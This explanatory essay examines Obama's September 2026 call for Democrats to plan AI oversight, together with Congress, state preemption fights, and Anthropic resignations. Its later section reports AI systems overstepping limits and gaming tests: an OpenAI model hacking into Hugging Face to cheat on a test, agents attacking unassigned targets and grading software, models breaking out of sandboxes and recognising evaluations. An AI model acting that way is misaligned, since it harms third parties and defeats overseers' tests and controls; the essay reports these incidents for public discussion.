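# Obama's September 2026 call for Democrats to make AI oversight central to their agenda

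## Congress, the parties and AI law in September 2026

At a private fundraiser in Manhattan on September 10, 2026, former president Barack Obama told donors and Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the Democrats in the US House of Representatives, that their party needed a clear public plan for artificial intelligence. The New York Times published an account on September 13, based on a partial transcript from Obama's office, and *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (Reuters, 2026) relayed it the same day. Part of the advice concerned what Democrats should do if they won back the House in the November 3 midterms, which covered the whole House, about a third of the Senate and many state offices. They won both chambers. Readers can therefore compare the advice with what the party has since done about AI oversight, meaning public control over how companies build AI and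 how people use it, through rules, tests, inspections, liability or investigations by Congress. The comparison runs only to early December 2026, and the new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so there are more plans and bills to look at than votes.

### Who held power

Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency when Obama spoke. The House Press Gallery's *Party Breakdown* listed 218 Republicans, 214 Democrats, one independent and two vacancies in the House. The independent, Kevin Kiley of California, caucused with the Republicans, according to Ballotpedia's *Everton Blair Jr. takes office* (2026). The Senate had 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and two independents who sided with the Democrats.

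Democrats needed a net gain of three seats on their 2024 result to win the House. In the Senate, where 35 seats were up, they needed four more seats for control because a Republican vice president broke ties.

The president stays in office whoever wins a midterm, unlike a prime minister who can lose power in a parliamentary election, and Donald Trump's term runs to January 2029. If he vetoes a bill by refusing to sign it, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber votes for it again. In the Senate, the filibuster means that most bills need 60 of 100 votes to reach a final vote. No plausible result on November 3 would have let Democrats write AI law alone. They stood to gain the power to block AI bills they disliked, decide which AI bills the House debated, and investigate.

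The Associated Press (2026), in *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, called AI a major election-year issue and tied much of the anger about it to data centers, the large computing sites that AI runs on. People in both parties were complaining about lost farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. Some Democrats in office had responded with temporary bans on new data centers, known as moratoriums. Meanwhile, the Times wrote in a passage quoted by Raw Story's *Barack Obama's warning to Dems on 'dangerous' development* (2026) that AI companies and allied groups had spent huge sums on the year's elections. Such donors can use a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

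### What a Speaker controls

Obama addressed Jeffries as a future Speaker, the officer who presides over the House and leads its majority party. When a new Congress meets, House members first elect a Speaker by a majority of the votes cast. Until then, the incoming majority's choice is called the Speaker-designate.

Much of the Speaker's power comes from influence over the House calendar. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, writes in *The Speaker of the House* (2017) that a week's delay can improve or ruin a controversial bill's chances. Thomas "Tip" O'Neill, the Democratic Speaker from 1977 to 1987, said that if a Speaker "doesn't want a certain bill to come up, it usually doesn't." The majority leader, who ranks second in the party, draws up the floor schedule in close consultation with the Speaker, according to another Congressional Research Service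 source.

A Speaker also influences the earlier stages of a bill's progress by referring each new measure to one or more committees. Under the Democratic rules described in the 2017 guide, a Democratic Speaker chairs the party's Steering and Policy Committee, which helps fill committee posts, and appoints up to 15 of its members. The Speaker also nominates the Democrats on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most major bills reach the floor.

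The Speaker also acts as a spokesman for the opposition when the president belongs to the other party. Obama wanted a framework from Jeffries for "a very public conversation" about AI, and a Speaker can start that conversation without the votes of 60 senators or the president's signature.

Committee chairs, who all come from the majority party, control most investigations. They decide which hearings to hold, and most can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) found that most House committees let the chair authorize a subpoena without a committee vote. Many chairs must first notify or consult the ranking member, the senior member from the other party. The chair of House Energy and Commerce, which handles a good deal of technology legislation, must notify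 the ranking member before issuing a subpoena and, where practicable, consult them 72 hours ahead. The ranking member can object but cannot block the subpoena. Senate committees usually require the ranking member's agreement.

Even in the House, only the full chamber can authorize enforcement of a subpoena against someone who ignores it. These committee rules apply to the Congress that ends in January 2027, and committees in the next Congress will adopt their own. In September 2026, as the minority party, House Democrats could question witnesses at hearings that Republicans had called and write to AI companies asking for voluntary cooperation. They could not open an official committee investigation or, without Republican votes, compel a company to produce anything.

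### Obama's standing in the party

Obama left the presidency in January 2017 and had no formal role in the Democratic Party when he gave this advice. An American party out of the White House has no equivalent of a leader of the opposition. Jeffries led the House Democrats, Chuck Schumer of New York led the Senate Democrats, and the party would not choose its next presidential candidate until 2028. The Times described a party with "no clear leader" in which many looked to Obama for guidance, and said his remarks carried "considerable weight."

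After the government shutdown of autumn 2025, Democrats were quarrelling over the senators on their side who had voted to end it. Obama told House Democrats to concentrate on winning back the House and work through their ideological differences afterwards, Good Morning America reported. He asked for more in his 2026 advice on AI, because a plan for AI would require the party to settle at least some of its differences.

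In July 2026, alumni of the Obama and Biden administrations launched the American Innovation Policy Forum, a group that aims to define a center-left position on AI ahead of 2028. It planned listening sessions around the country to collect local concerns and take them to Washington, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). Its launch suggests that Democrats had not yet agreed on a position to campaign on.

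Obama has no vote in the House, no say over who chairs a committee and no place in the negotiations over a bill, so his call can affect AI law only through people who have those powers.

### Federal law on AI

In September 2026 the United States had no major federal statute on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, built by a few large companies. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) reported in February that Congress had passed no major AI legislation and that the Trump administration had taken a very hands-off approach. Congress had acted on narrower matters, such as in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including ones made with AI. General laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection also apply to AI companies. But no federal statute specified what developers of frontier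 models had to test before release or to whom they had to report the results.

Democrats had no major AI law to point to when Obama urged them to lead on the issue. They did little to put guardrails on AI when they controlled Congress, as Axios noted in *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* (2025). But they last held both chambers from January 2021 to January 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only about five weeks before that period ended. Few voters had been asking for AI rules.

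In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. A new president can cancel an executive order with a signature, and Trump canceled Biden's in January 2025, ending the reporting requirement more than a year and a half before Obama spoke. In a later order of his own, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry."

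### State laws and the order against them

States had filled some of the gaps in federal AI law. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and transparency among the subjects of state laws.

Colorado's and California's AI laws address different problems. Colorado's SB24-205, which the governor signed in 2024, puts duties on both the developers of AI systems and the businesses that deploy them to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when software helps decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. California's SB 53 requires frontier AI companies to publish their safety procedures. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, listed it among the state laws already in force in 2026. California's law is much closer to what people in the AI safety debate mean by oversight.

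Trump moved against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, with Executive Order 14365. The argument for the order, which many technology companies make, is that 50 sets of state rules are expensive to follow, especially for start-ups, and slow American firms in a race with foreign rivals. Trump's stated goal was a "minimally burdensome national standard." He wanted preemption, in which a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject.

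A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on indirect means, such as litigation. Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo to all its employees, followed on January 9. Trump also gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and say which of them the task force should take up. The list had to include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The administration could try to stretch the second category to cover a publication rule like California's.

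Trump also used federal funding to put pressure on states. States with laws on the Commerce list were to lose access to the remaining funds in a federal broadband program that were not meant for building networks. He also told agencies to review their other discretionary grants and consider giving them only to states that agreed not to pass or enforce conflicting AI laws.

The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state law. Finally, Trump asked two advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026.

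That bill was supposed to leave some state laws in place, including child safety protections and rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. A state moratorium on data centers would therefore probably survive the kind of preemption Trump asked for, but a state safety rule for frontier models might not. These exemptions apply only to the proposed bill, and the Federal Register text does not list them in its sections on lawsuits and funding.

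Sanders and Schneier (2026), in the Guardian essay *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, wrote that the order "neutered" the states' ability to regulate AI. *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, is more cautious and more convincing on the law. The Commerce Department must first refer a state law to the Justice Department, which must then sue and persuade a court to block it. This can take a long time and may fail, and companies still have to comply until a court rules. Sanders and Schneier have a better case on the politics, because a threat to withhold grants can discourage a state legislature without a court ruling.

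Colorado's AI law, the only one Trump had singled out in the order, became the test case (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to stop the law before its planned start on June 30, and the Justice Department joined the suit later that month (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). The department argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies guard against unintended differences in outcome by race or sex, yet excuses some discrimination meant to promote diversity. The state's attorney general then reportedly agreed to a suspension before the law was due to start (FindKnowDo, *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law*).

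A federal statute would block state AI laws far more effectively than lawsuits brought one state at a time, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Any new attempt would also have to pass the House, where a Democratic Speaker will decide from January 2027 whether it gets a vote.

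## What Obama told Jeffries at the September fundraiser

Obama's remarks on AI answered a question from Jeffries, who had asked how Democrats should handle the subject in a Congress that had done little about it. The public knows his answer mostly from a partial transcript, which the New York Times based its report on and the Associated Press also quoted. Obama's office did not immediately reply when Reuters asked for comment.

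The rest of the conversation is not public, and neither is the exact wording of Jeffries's question, which the Times got from two people rather than from the transcript. That detail comes from Sundance (2026), *Barack Obama Tells Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries to Organize the AI Control*, a hostile post on a conservative blog that reprints several paragraphs of the Times report. Obama's quotations are probably accurate because his office provided them from the transcript, but the office chose a part of the private conversation that it was content for voters to read.

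Obama spoke on a Thursday, when an Anthropic researcher's public resignation was already in the news. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development that Saturday, and the Times published its report on Sunday. Obama could not have been responding to Amodei's appeal, though many readers must have seen the two stories within a day of each other.

### What he said about AI

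Obama described AI as "moving very fast in private hands" and said it could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it." In the published part of the answer, he did not say whether he feared accidents, criminals, a system that escapes human control or the power of the companies. The phrase "private hands" suggests that the companies' power was at least part of his concern.

Obama said AI would be beneficial if the country got on top of it, and gave two examples, faster drug development and "pathways for a clean energy future." A drug company can use AI to look for a medicine whether or not Congress has passed a safety law, but Obama had connected regulation to such benefits in earlier remarks to members of his foundation's leadership programs, which appear in the Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead*. He argued that public regulation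 should prevent bad results and also push companies toward "the things that we really need," since private companies control the technology and might otherwise keep most of the gains. He pointed out that government had helped to pay for earlier technologies, including the internet, but did not explain how it would steer AI.

Obama told Jeffries that Democrats should be able to say "Here's our plan for safety" and have another plan for "making sure our kids are not corrupted by this." He gave each plan one line and didn't say what either would contain. The plan for children could mean rules on companion chatbots used by teenagers, on sexual images or on homework done by AI, and each would need a different law.

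Obama said he would think about the economic effects "in very concrete ways" and ask where job losses would hit. Raw Story quoted another question from the Times report, about how Democrats would respond if many more people could not find full-time work because AI had made them redundant. Obama offered no answer, but asking where the losses will fall is a sensible place to start, because a party that expects them among junior office staff in big cities would write a different bill from one that expects them among truck drivers.

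Obama also said he was no "doomer," a nickname for people who expect AI to end in human extinction or something close to it. He still seems to take the risks seriously. Discussing AI's dangers at Colgate University in New York State later that month, he said nobody could fully rule out a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, getting out of human control. InternetUA covered the remarks in *Компанії самі це не вирішать* (2026), a Ukrainian article whose title means "Companies will not solve this themselves."

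Other dangers worried him more. He said an AI system told to maximize investment returns might cause a blackout if it calculated that one would help. He also worried that people with bad intentions might use a powerful model to make smallpox or attack critical infrastructure. He declined the doomer label, but the dangers he described could kill many people.

### Three requests to different people

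Obama asked different people for different things, and some of the coverage ran them together.

Obama's request to Jeffries applied only if Democrats won the House. "Once you are speaker," he said, the Democrats should "put together a framework for a very public conversation." He was asking for much less than a bill. A set of published principles and a series of hearings in 2027 might be enough.

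Obama asked more of the people who will run for president in 2028, saying they should make AI one of their "central agendas" and "have a very clear plan" for its safety and economic problems. He doesn't describe AI as central anywhere else in the published remarks.

The advice to campaign on AI rests on the words "I would talk about this," which introduce the lines about plans for safety and for children. The Associated Press took them to mean that Democrats should make AI a campaign issue, a natural reading of a former president's remarks at a fundraiser less than eight weeks before an election. But Obama named no election in that sentence, and Raw Story printed it straight after the line about Jeffries becoming Speaker, as if it described what Jeffries should say in 2027. Outsiders cannot tell which he meant without the full transcript.

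Obama's published words do not support the common summary that he wanted AI oversight at the center of the Democrats' midterm agenda. The idea of AI as central comes from the advice to the 2028 candidates, and the word "oversight" is in none of the published quotations from the fundraiser. The Times headline was "Obama Urges Democrats to Move A.I. Oversight to the Center of Their Agenda," which does not mention the midterms, according to Lyman (2026) in *You Know The AI Panic Is An Op*, an opinion piece for the conservative site the Federalist.

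Other outlets changed the meaning further when they picked up the story. In *Обама закликає демократів мати «чіткий план» захисту штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian summary of the Times report, Dmytro Syzov (2026) wrote that Obama had told Democrats in general to make AI one of their central priorities, with no reference to 2028. Sundance announced that an AI control bill would be the party's first priority after the midterms. Obama had not mentioned a bill or ranked AI against anything else.

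At most, Obama asked this year's candidates to talk about AI and have plans for it, which is less than asking them to put it at the center of their campaigns. The loose summary is still right about the direction. A party that means to act on AI in 2027 has good reason to campaign on it in 2026, because the winners can then claim that voters backed them, and Obama may well have thought so.

He also made no appeal to the public's distrust of AI, at least in the words his office released. The newspaper, not Obama, described AI anxiety as "a rare issue that many Republican and Democratic voters can agree on" and said some Democrats saw a chance to draw a contrast with Trump. Obama had talked about public unease in the Obama Foundation account, where he said people already sensed that AI might take their jobs, worsen the problems of social media and change how their children learn. He drew a lesson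 about educating the public rather than campaigning, saying leaders should explain the technology so that people can ask those in power the right questions.

### How his position has changed since 2016

Obama has been talking about AI for a decade, and he now wants much more regulation than he did as president. His White House published two reports on AI in late 2016. The October report cited a general view among outside commenters that broad regulation of AI research would be a mistake at that stage, and it favored adapting existing rules for products such as cars and aircraft. The December report, on automation and jobs, recommended training and a stronger safety net for workers. In a magazine interview that autumn, Obama said government should regulate lightly while a technology is young and get more involved as it matures.

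In a November 2023 interview with the technology site the Verge, a year after ChatGPT came out, Obama asked what "rules of the road" democracies should set for a technology developed mainly by private companies. Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs* summarizes the interview. He hoped for standards that would cross borders, and for governments to teach people that AI is "a tool, not a buddy." He also predicted that AI would force a "much more robust" public conversation about rules. As an example of a worker at risk, he described a young lawyer whose research memos ChatGPT might write better. He was still using junior lawyers as an example at Colgate in 2026.

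The Obama Foundation account, online by late August 2026, comes closest to what Obama told Jeffries about two weeks later. He called for "some public regulatory structure" in the United States as a starting point, and said he had not yet seen an effective one. He added that the public was already interested in AI but "nobody's structuring the conversation in a trustworthy way." That probably explains why he spoke at the fundraiser of a framework for a public conversation. He seems to consider this a job in its own right, though the phrase can sound like a politician's way of putting off a decision. He told the foundation's leaders that educating the public was the most important thing anyone could do about AI for now.

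He was also more specific with them than with Jeffries. He suggested that people working on AI should rally around a short list of issues: job displacement, safeguards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and watermarks that help people tell real content from fake. Neither agents nor watermarks came up in the published part of the fundraiser remarks.

Soon afterwards, Obama publicly called for legislation, which he had not done in the published part of his answer to Jeffries. In a statement Lyman quoted on September 16, he called on Washington to produce "concrete proposals, laws and regulations" on serious safety concerns, anticipate the effects on jobs and children, and spread the benefits widely. "We can't stuff AI back in a box," he said, but people could decide together how to develop and use it. He wanted federal safety laws and did not think voluntary industry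 standards were enough, according to the Free Press Journal's *Obama Backs AI Safety Laws, Warns Of 'Potential Catastrophe' Without Regulation*.

Obama no longer favors the light regulation he supported in 2016, but the change is arguably consistent with his view then that government should step in further as a technology matured. At Colgate, he argued that AI was entering a phase in which models do a growing share of the work of improving themselves. His interest in jobs has barely changed in ten years.

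### Obama's talks with Amodei and Altman

Syzov, citing the Times report, writes that Obama has offered to be a sounding board for AI executives and has spoken with both Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The content and timing of those conversations are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Obama knew that Amodei was about to call for a slowdown.

The contacts could improve his advice by giving him information about unreleased systems that most politicians lack, if the executives chose to share it. They could also make it worse, because they give two companies with a great deal at stake direct access to one of the most influential people in the Democratic Party. His remarks since then do not appear to favor either company. At Colgate he said the commercial pressure on AI developers was among his biggest worries, along with the speed of progress and the lack of proper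 regulation, InternetUA reported.

### Jeffries's reply

Jeffries said in a written reply to the Times that Obama was right about the need for decisive action on AI, and that Republicans had abandoned their responsibility to govern on behalf of the American people. The published part of his reply did not promise the framework Obama had asked for.

Jeffries told ABC's *This Week* the same day that lawmakers had to "act urgently" and should take decisive action to "slow down the pace of development," as the companies' chief executives had suggested. House Democrats would meet that Tuesday, and AI would be a high priority, according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). In his published remarks, Obama had not asked for a slowdown. The difference may be due to timing, since Jeffries spoke the day after Amodei's appeal and Obama spoke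 two days before it.

Jeffries already wanted Congress to act on AI. At a CNBC summit for chief executives before the fundraiser, he had called an executive order on AI that Trump issued that day incomplete and voluntary, and said it would "have no credibility with the American people." According to a transcript from the Office of the House Democratic Leader, he also said that Congress would have to act, and that Democrats would work in the next Congress to revive a bipartisan process that the other side had ended. Jeffries was describing negotiations among lawmakers from both parties, while Obama wanted the debate held publicly, in front of voters.

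### Criticism of the remarks

Obama can be criticized for telling Democrats to have a plan without offering one. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026), published in August, had already argued that voters had "no idea" what most Democrats wanted to do about regulating AI models, AI in schools or disruption in the labor market. In May, its reporter had asked Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts what Democrats would do differently on AI if they ran the committees, "even just something small." Markey answered that they would hold hearings. The framework for a very public conversation that Obama called for is not clearly an improvement on hearings.

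In Obama's defense, he was answering Jeffries, who would have to get a plan past the House Democrats. A detailed proposal from a former president might have split them before the election, or tied Jeffries to a bill he had not negotiated. Obama's later statement went further and asked for laws. But other Democrats were more specific that week. Lyman quotes Representative Ro Khanna of California, who wanted a ban on self-improving AI and a federal agency to regulate the technology, and former vice president Kamala Harris, who wanted a treaty with countries such as China. Obama has named subjects for a plan but has not said what he would put in a bill.

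Greg Sargent of the New Republic worried instead that Democrats' arguments about AI were "way too narrow to dramatize the real stakes," though he thought most of them held "more or less the right position" (*The Real Reason Obama's Harsh Warning to Dems About AI Is So Unnerving*, 2026). He was criticizing the party and took Obama's warning seriously, but his criticism also applies to the fundraiser remarks, in which Obama divided AI into safety, children and jobs. A party could address two of the three by passing a child safety law and a retraining program, and still leave companies to build ever more powerful systems as before.

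Obama kept to everyday concerns because, as he told the foundation's leaders, people like them lose support by "sounding like we're talking down to people." A parent who worries about a chatbot may stop listening if a politician begins with superintelligence. This is good advice for opening a conversation, but it is less helpful for deciding what the law should cover, and on that question Sargent has the better argument.

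Some conservatives objected to the timing. In a New York Post column, *Obama and the Dems are suspiciously sounding the 'AI apocalypse' alarm*, Miranda Devine (2026) compared the alarm to what she calls the climate hoax and found it convenient that it had intensified as the midterm season began. Lyman suspected that party leaders were working from shared talking points, because Obama, Harris, Jeffries, Khanna and former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg had all spoken up within a few days.

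A simpler explanation for the burst of statements is that politicians tend to comment on the same news at the same time. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned publicly, and the heads of the leading companies had just said they favored slowing down. The Democrats on Lyman's list also asked for different things, while politicians using shared talking points usually ask for the same things. Obama had been making much the same case since at least 2023. The critics have a stronger argument about the publicity. Obama's office did not have to give the Times a transcript of a private event in the middle of a campaign, and it presumably saw some advantage in doing so.

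Sundance raised the most substantial objection, though on thin evidence. According to the post, the chief executive of a large technology company said before the 2024 election that the industry would return to the Democrats once it had its AI systems, because it needed regulation to shut out competitors. The largest firms would write the rules, using talk of safety as cover. The blog does not name the executive, and one private prediction proves little about anyone's motives.

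Still, rules that cost every firm the same amount help the biggest, because a trillion-dollar company can hire a hundred people to handle safety paperwork and a start-up cannot. It also looks awkward that Obama has been talking to the heads of two of the companies that would benefit.

Obama would answer that the market is heading that way without any rules. He told the foundation's leaders that AI is very expensive to develop and controlled by a few private companies, and that he wanted regulation so that the technology "doesn't just benefit a few wealthy corporations." Whether a law would have that effect depends on whom it covers. California's SB 53 applies its publication requirement to frontier AI companies, so a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has nothing to publish. A federal license that every developer had to buy would fit Sundance's theory much better.

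## The Anthropic resignation, the call to slow down and Trump's response

In July, before Obama's remarks, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had hacked on its own into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident," according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). The incident gave politicians a real example of something AI safety researchers had long warned about.

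The system was taking a test at the time. OpenAI said the system had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and found ways to reach secret information that would help it cheat. Amodei later described a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to break into the software grading their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

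Some people said the AI had gone "rogue." Researchers replied that the word may make software sound too human, since the system was working toward a goal that people had set. That is a fair point about language, but it isn't very reassuring, because OpenAI set a narrow goal and the system attacked another company while working toward it.

OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Amodei considers the Anthropic incident less severe than OpenAI's.

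### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation on X on September 8, two days before the fundraiser. Over three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," and that people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

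Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems, a view close to Obama's worry about AI in "private hands."

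He offered little evidence of wrongdoing. In *Scoop*, an Axios interview whose headline calls him a whistleblower, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors (Mills, 2026). He was worried about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that the industry's fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive, and that it helped people justify pushing ahead.

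Coxon told Mills that models now recognize when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of working with them. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, the result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. He also pointed to the recent hacking incidents and to industry leaders who had publicly acknowledged that human extinction was possible. None of this was secret, but people paid attention because an insider said it while leaving the industry.

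Marketing is a poor explanation for Coxon's post, although skeptics have long suspected AI companies of advertising the dangers of their products to make them look powerful. He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, while the company was preparing to go public. He still had equity in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI too.

### The second researcher

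Reuters wrote of warnings from "two Anthropic researchers," but only one of them, Coxon, had resigned. The other, Evan Hubinger, leads alignment science at Anthropic, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. IT之家's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction in Congress, names both researchers.

Hubinger replied to Coxon on X the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that work toward one was not clearly on track.

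The figure is one person's judgment, and nobody can check it against past cases. It also covers a longer period than Coxon's warning about the end of the 2020s. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is stronger evidence, because he runs the work in question and had strong reason to make it sound better than it was.

A third researcher, Joe Benton, did leave Anthropic. In a post on September 11, he wrote that he had quit a safety team "to hold AI companies accountable." He said many safety researchers he knew felt trapped. If they stopped, less conscientious people would replace them, and if they continued, they might take part in enormous harm.

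An Anthropic spokesperson said on Thursday that the company would keep testing its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and that it wanted to discuss the pace of new releases with the rest of the industry, IT之家 reported. Anthropic did not try to rebut its researchers. Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down. OpenAI had also endorsed mandatory national safety requirements. AI researchers outside the companies backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

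### Alarm in both parties

By Friday morning, a growing number of lawmakers wanted new AI rules, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). One House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

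Republicans also took up the issue. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas discussed legislation on AI's catastrophic risks on the television program *The View*. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida urged Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to call a special session on AI.

Cruz and Luna had not agreed to any particular law, but they were already saying in public that Congress should act. This was awkward for Democrats who hoped to campaign as the party that took AI seriously. They could draw a much clearer contrast with Trump.

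### Amodei's three steps

Amodei had been moving toward supporting regulation for some time. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. In June 2026, Amodei called for binding rules modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, including mandatory technical testing of frontier models.

On September 12 Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the internet through a network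 of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two would be well spent. He did not want companies to stop training models.

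Amodei's plan would first have each frontier company let a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised them desks, badges and laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step immediately and wanted governments to require it of the other companies.

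Under the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, so the companies would need the government's help, possibly through waivers. This step would address Coxon's complaint because no company would have to slow down alone. It would also let the leading companies slow down without losing their positions to each other, which may worry critics of big technology firms.

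In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei considered a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

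### What Altman and Musk agreed to

Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and committed OpenAI to using them. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. OpenAI also said it would hold off on going public that year while it continued its safety efforts.

Musk wrote that "Dario is right." That is an endorsement, and he did not attach a commitment to it.

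Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised to give evaluators access, which would make a slowdown easier to verify, but neither had agreed to limit its own pace. Headlines about rivals agreeing to slow down therefore overstated what the companies had promised. Still, Democrats who wanted regulation could now quote people from the industry they wanted to regulate, and Jeffries did so the next day.

### Trump's answer

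Trump had already dismissed the extinction warnings that week, saying he worried more about losing the AI race. On Sunday, September 13, reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there, "because whoever wins AI wins." He said "we can put guardrails" but didn't name any. He blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen," according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

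Trump also suggested that winning the race would help with the risks. An American lead does help against the danger of a rival government having more powerful AI, but it does little about the danger OpenAI had demonstrated in July, that of a system escaping control inside an American company.

His point about China is harder to dismiss. Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead, and argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. But he hoped to gain a year or two. If the American lead is shorter than that, a slowdown could erase it unless China slows down too, and Amodei admitted that Chinese cooperation would be difficult to get.

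Other Republicans were more open to action. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, expected officials responsible for cyber, science and technology policy to meet that week to discuss next steps. He said Trump might also meet members of Congress and "wants to hear from them as well." Johnson called the matter a top priority and wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and one big meeting with industry leaders. He shared Trump's concern about China and asked people not to panic.

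Trump's tone hardened the next day. The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that he called attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and presented himself as the only guardrail it needed. The Irish Times' *The vast majority of Americans are hostile to AI* (2026) quoted him describing that guardrail as a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT." The remarks gave a clear contrast to Democrats who were looking for one.

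### Jeffries and the caucus meeting

Jeffries went on ABC and called for a slowdown the same Sunday that Trump made his comments in Ireland. Jeffries also criticized Republican leaders for letting House members go home for the last part of September.

Later in the interview, the host asked Jeffries whether he was confident of becoming Speaker. He turned to what Democrats would do with a majority: lower the cost of living, gas, groceries and housing, make health care affordable and fight corruption, ABC News reported. He did not list AI. The omission may mean little, since he had already discussed AI at length, but he chose the other subjects when he was asking for votes.

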